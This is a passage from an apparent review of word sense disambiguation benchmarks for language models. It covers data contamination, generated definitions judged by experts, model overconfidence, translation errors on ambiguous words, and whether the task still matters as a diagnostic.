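Models that already exist can't have memorised the labels of a new test. Meconi and colleagues made one by labelling more than 5,500 words in 1,000 sentences from news sources. GPT-4o scored 84.3 on it, compared with 82.3 on ALL_NEW. The new sentences may be easier, so it is more useful to compare GPT-4o with ConSeC. The two were level on ALL_NEW, but GPT-4o was clearly ahead on the new test. If memorised labels had raised GPT-4o's score on ALL_NEW, it should have fallen behind ConSeC on the new test. Meconi and colleagues call this "unequivocal evidence" against contamination, which is too strong,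 because ConSeC may have done worse for other reasons, such as having learned SemCor's labelling conventions. They have since released the data, so later models may have been trained on it.

LexEN has the same problem now that its labels are public. Its files contain a canary, a unique string that would show a model had read them if the model reproduced it. However, a model can learn the labels without reproducing the string.

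### From choosing a sense to explaining it

A model that picks the right definition from a list has not shown that it could have supplied the meaning itself, because it may have ruled out the other options. The standard task also doesn't test whether a model notices that the right sense is missing from the list. Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch argue in *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* that working out a word's senses from raw text, with no list, is much harder.

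A fixed list of senses can also make a model look worse than it is, by forcing it to choose between ones that hardly differ. Meconi and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B express meanings in their own words. The models wrote a dictionary-style definition, explained the word freely, and wrote three new sentences that used it in the same sense, and an expert judged the results.

| Task | Llama-3.3-70B, ALL_NEW | GPT-4o, ALL_NEW | Llama-3.3-70B, 42D | GPT-4o, 42D |
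|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | 85% | 90% | 73% | 81% |
| Free explanation | 96% | 96% | 84% | 97% |
| Three new sentences | 93% | 93% | 81% | 92% |

Llama's free explanations of words in the new news sentences scored 98%, the highest result, and GPT-4o's scored 97%. The published percentages suggest that this sample had about 100 words, so the difference amounts to about one word and doesn't show that Llama is better. Llama's weaker results on the 42D sample, which apparently had only 37 words, suggest that it has trouble with rare senses even when it doesn't have to choose from a list.

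GPT-4o explains about 96% of words well but picks the gold definition only about 82% of the time. Part of that gap is real knowledge that choosing from a list of definitions doesn't measure, and part comes from easier marking, since an explanation can be too vague to be wrong. For example, "the open land around the church" would be a good explanation of "fields", but it fits both of the WordNet senses a model would have to choose between in a benchmark. The expert who marked the explanations was also judging answers the models had already written, and accepting an answer is easier than producing one.

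Some failures were obvious. Given a sentence that described bell-ringers as absorbed in their ritual, GPT-4o wrote a new one in which the "ringers" were chess grandmasters. In the multiple-choice comparison, GPT-4o made 70 errors and a human annotator made 35. A second expert judged 25 of GPT-4o's errors serious, but only 2 of the annotator's. GPT-4o therefore made twice as many errors overall but about twelve times as many serious ones, a difference that accuracy alone doesn't show.

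Automatic scoring of definitions is less trustworthy. Basile and colleagues compared generated definitions with the dictionary's, using one measure of shared wording and another of similar meaning. Between the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, multiple-choice accuracy rose from 56% to 75%, but the meaning score barely moved, from 0.864 to 0.867. Fine-tuning the smallest version on dictionary definitions raised its wording score from 0.23 to 0.74, while the largest version scored 0.24. The smallest version had learned to write like the dictionary, so its higher score doesn't show that it understood the words better.

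Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) reach a less favourable view of language models in *RoDEval*. They tested five models on how many of a word's senses they had learned, how stable their answers were, how reliable their confidence was and how well they wrote definitions. They attribute wrong choices mainly to senses the models had never fully learned, rather than to options the models overlooked. The models were also persistently overconfident, so a user can't reliably catch their errors by having a person check only the low-confidence answers.

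They also found that larger models were not meaningfully better at writing definitions. Basile and colleagues' meaning scores fit that finding, but the scores may hardly change with model size just because the measure is insensitive. In Meconi and colleagues' test, which a person marked, GPT-4o's definitions were better than Llama's.

In a different test, Yae and others replaced the target word with an invented one, so that models couldn't use what they knew about the word, and listed the original word's senses as options. According to Navigli, GPT-4's accuracy fell to about 56%, and smaller models scored below 40%. Navigli reasonably concludes that the models rely partly on what they already know about a word, including which senses are common. This reliance isn't necessarily a fault, because a person would also do worse without knowing the word, and some sentences don't contain enough information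 to identify the sense.

### Whether the task is obsolete

Navigli describes the case some researchers make that WSD no longer matters as a separate task. They argue that older translation programs might have needed a component that chose each word's sense before the rest could work, but a language model translates, summarises and answers questions without naming senses. It deals with ambiguity along the way, and adding an explicit WSD step would seldom improve the result.

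Navigli accepts most of this but argues that WSD is still useful as a diagnostic test. Fluent output can hide misunderstandings, whereas sense labeling requires a model to choose one meaning, which others can check. The main evidence is DiBiMT, a translation test built around ambiguous words. GPT-4 translated these words suitably only about 70% of the time, and about 60% in some languages. When it failed, it had often chosen the more common meaning. Standard measures of translation quality can miss such errors because one wrong word changes little in a long text.

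GPT-4 is now an old model, so those figures probably understate what current systems can do. They are still evidence against the claim that models resolve ambiguity well enough that nobody needs to test for it. A program may not need a WSD component, but its users may still need to know which words it misunderstands.

Performance outside English is another reason to keep testing, although the evidence is uneven. The largest model that Basile and colleagues tested scored 75% in English, 63% in Italian and 80% in German. The German test had only 230 items, so its score has a margin of error of about five points. The tests also used different sentences and dictionaries for each language, so the results don't show that the model understands German words better than English ones.

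The standard English test is becoming less useful as a diagnostic because the best models' scores are so close. It still separates Phi 4 Mini from GPT-5.5, but it can't reliably rank the top three. Navigli recommends reporting results separately for rare senses and specialist subjects, testing more languages, and checking which sense a model relies on when it writes or translates. Those tests would need enough items to separate the models, and a set the size of 42D is too small.
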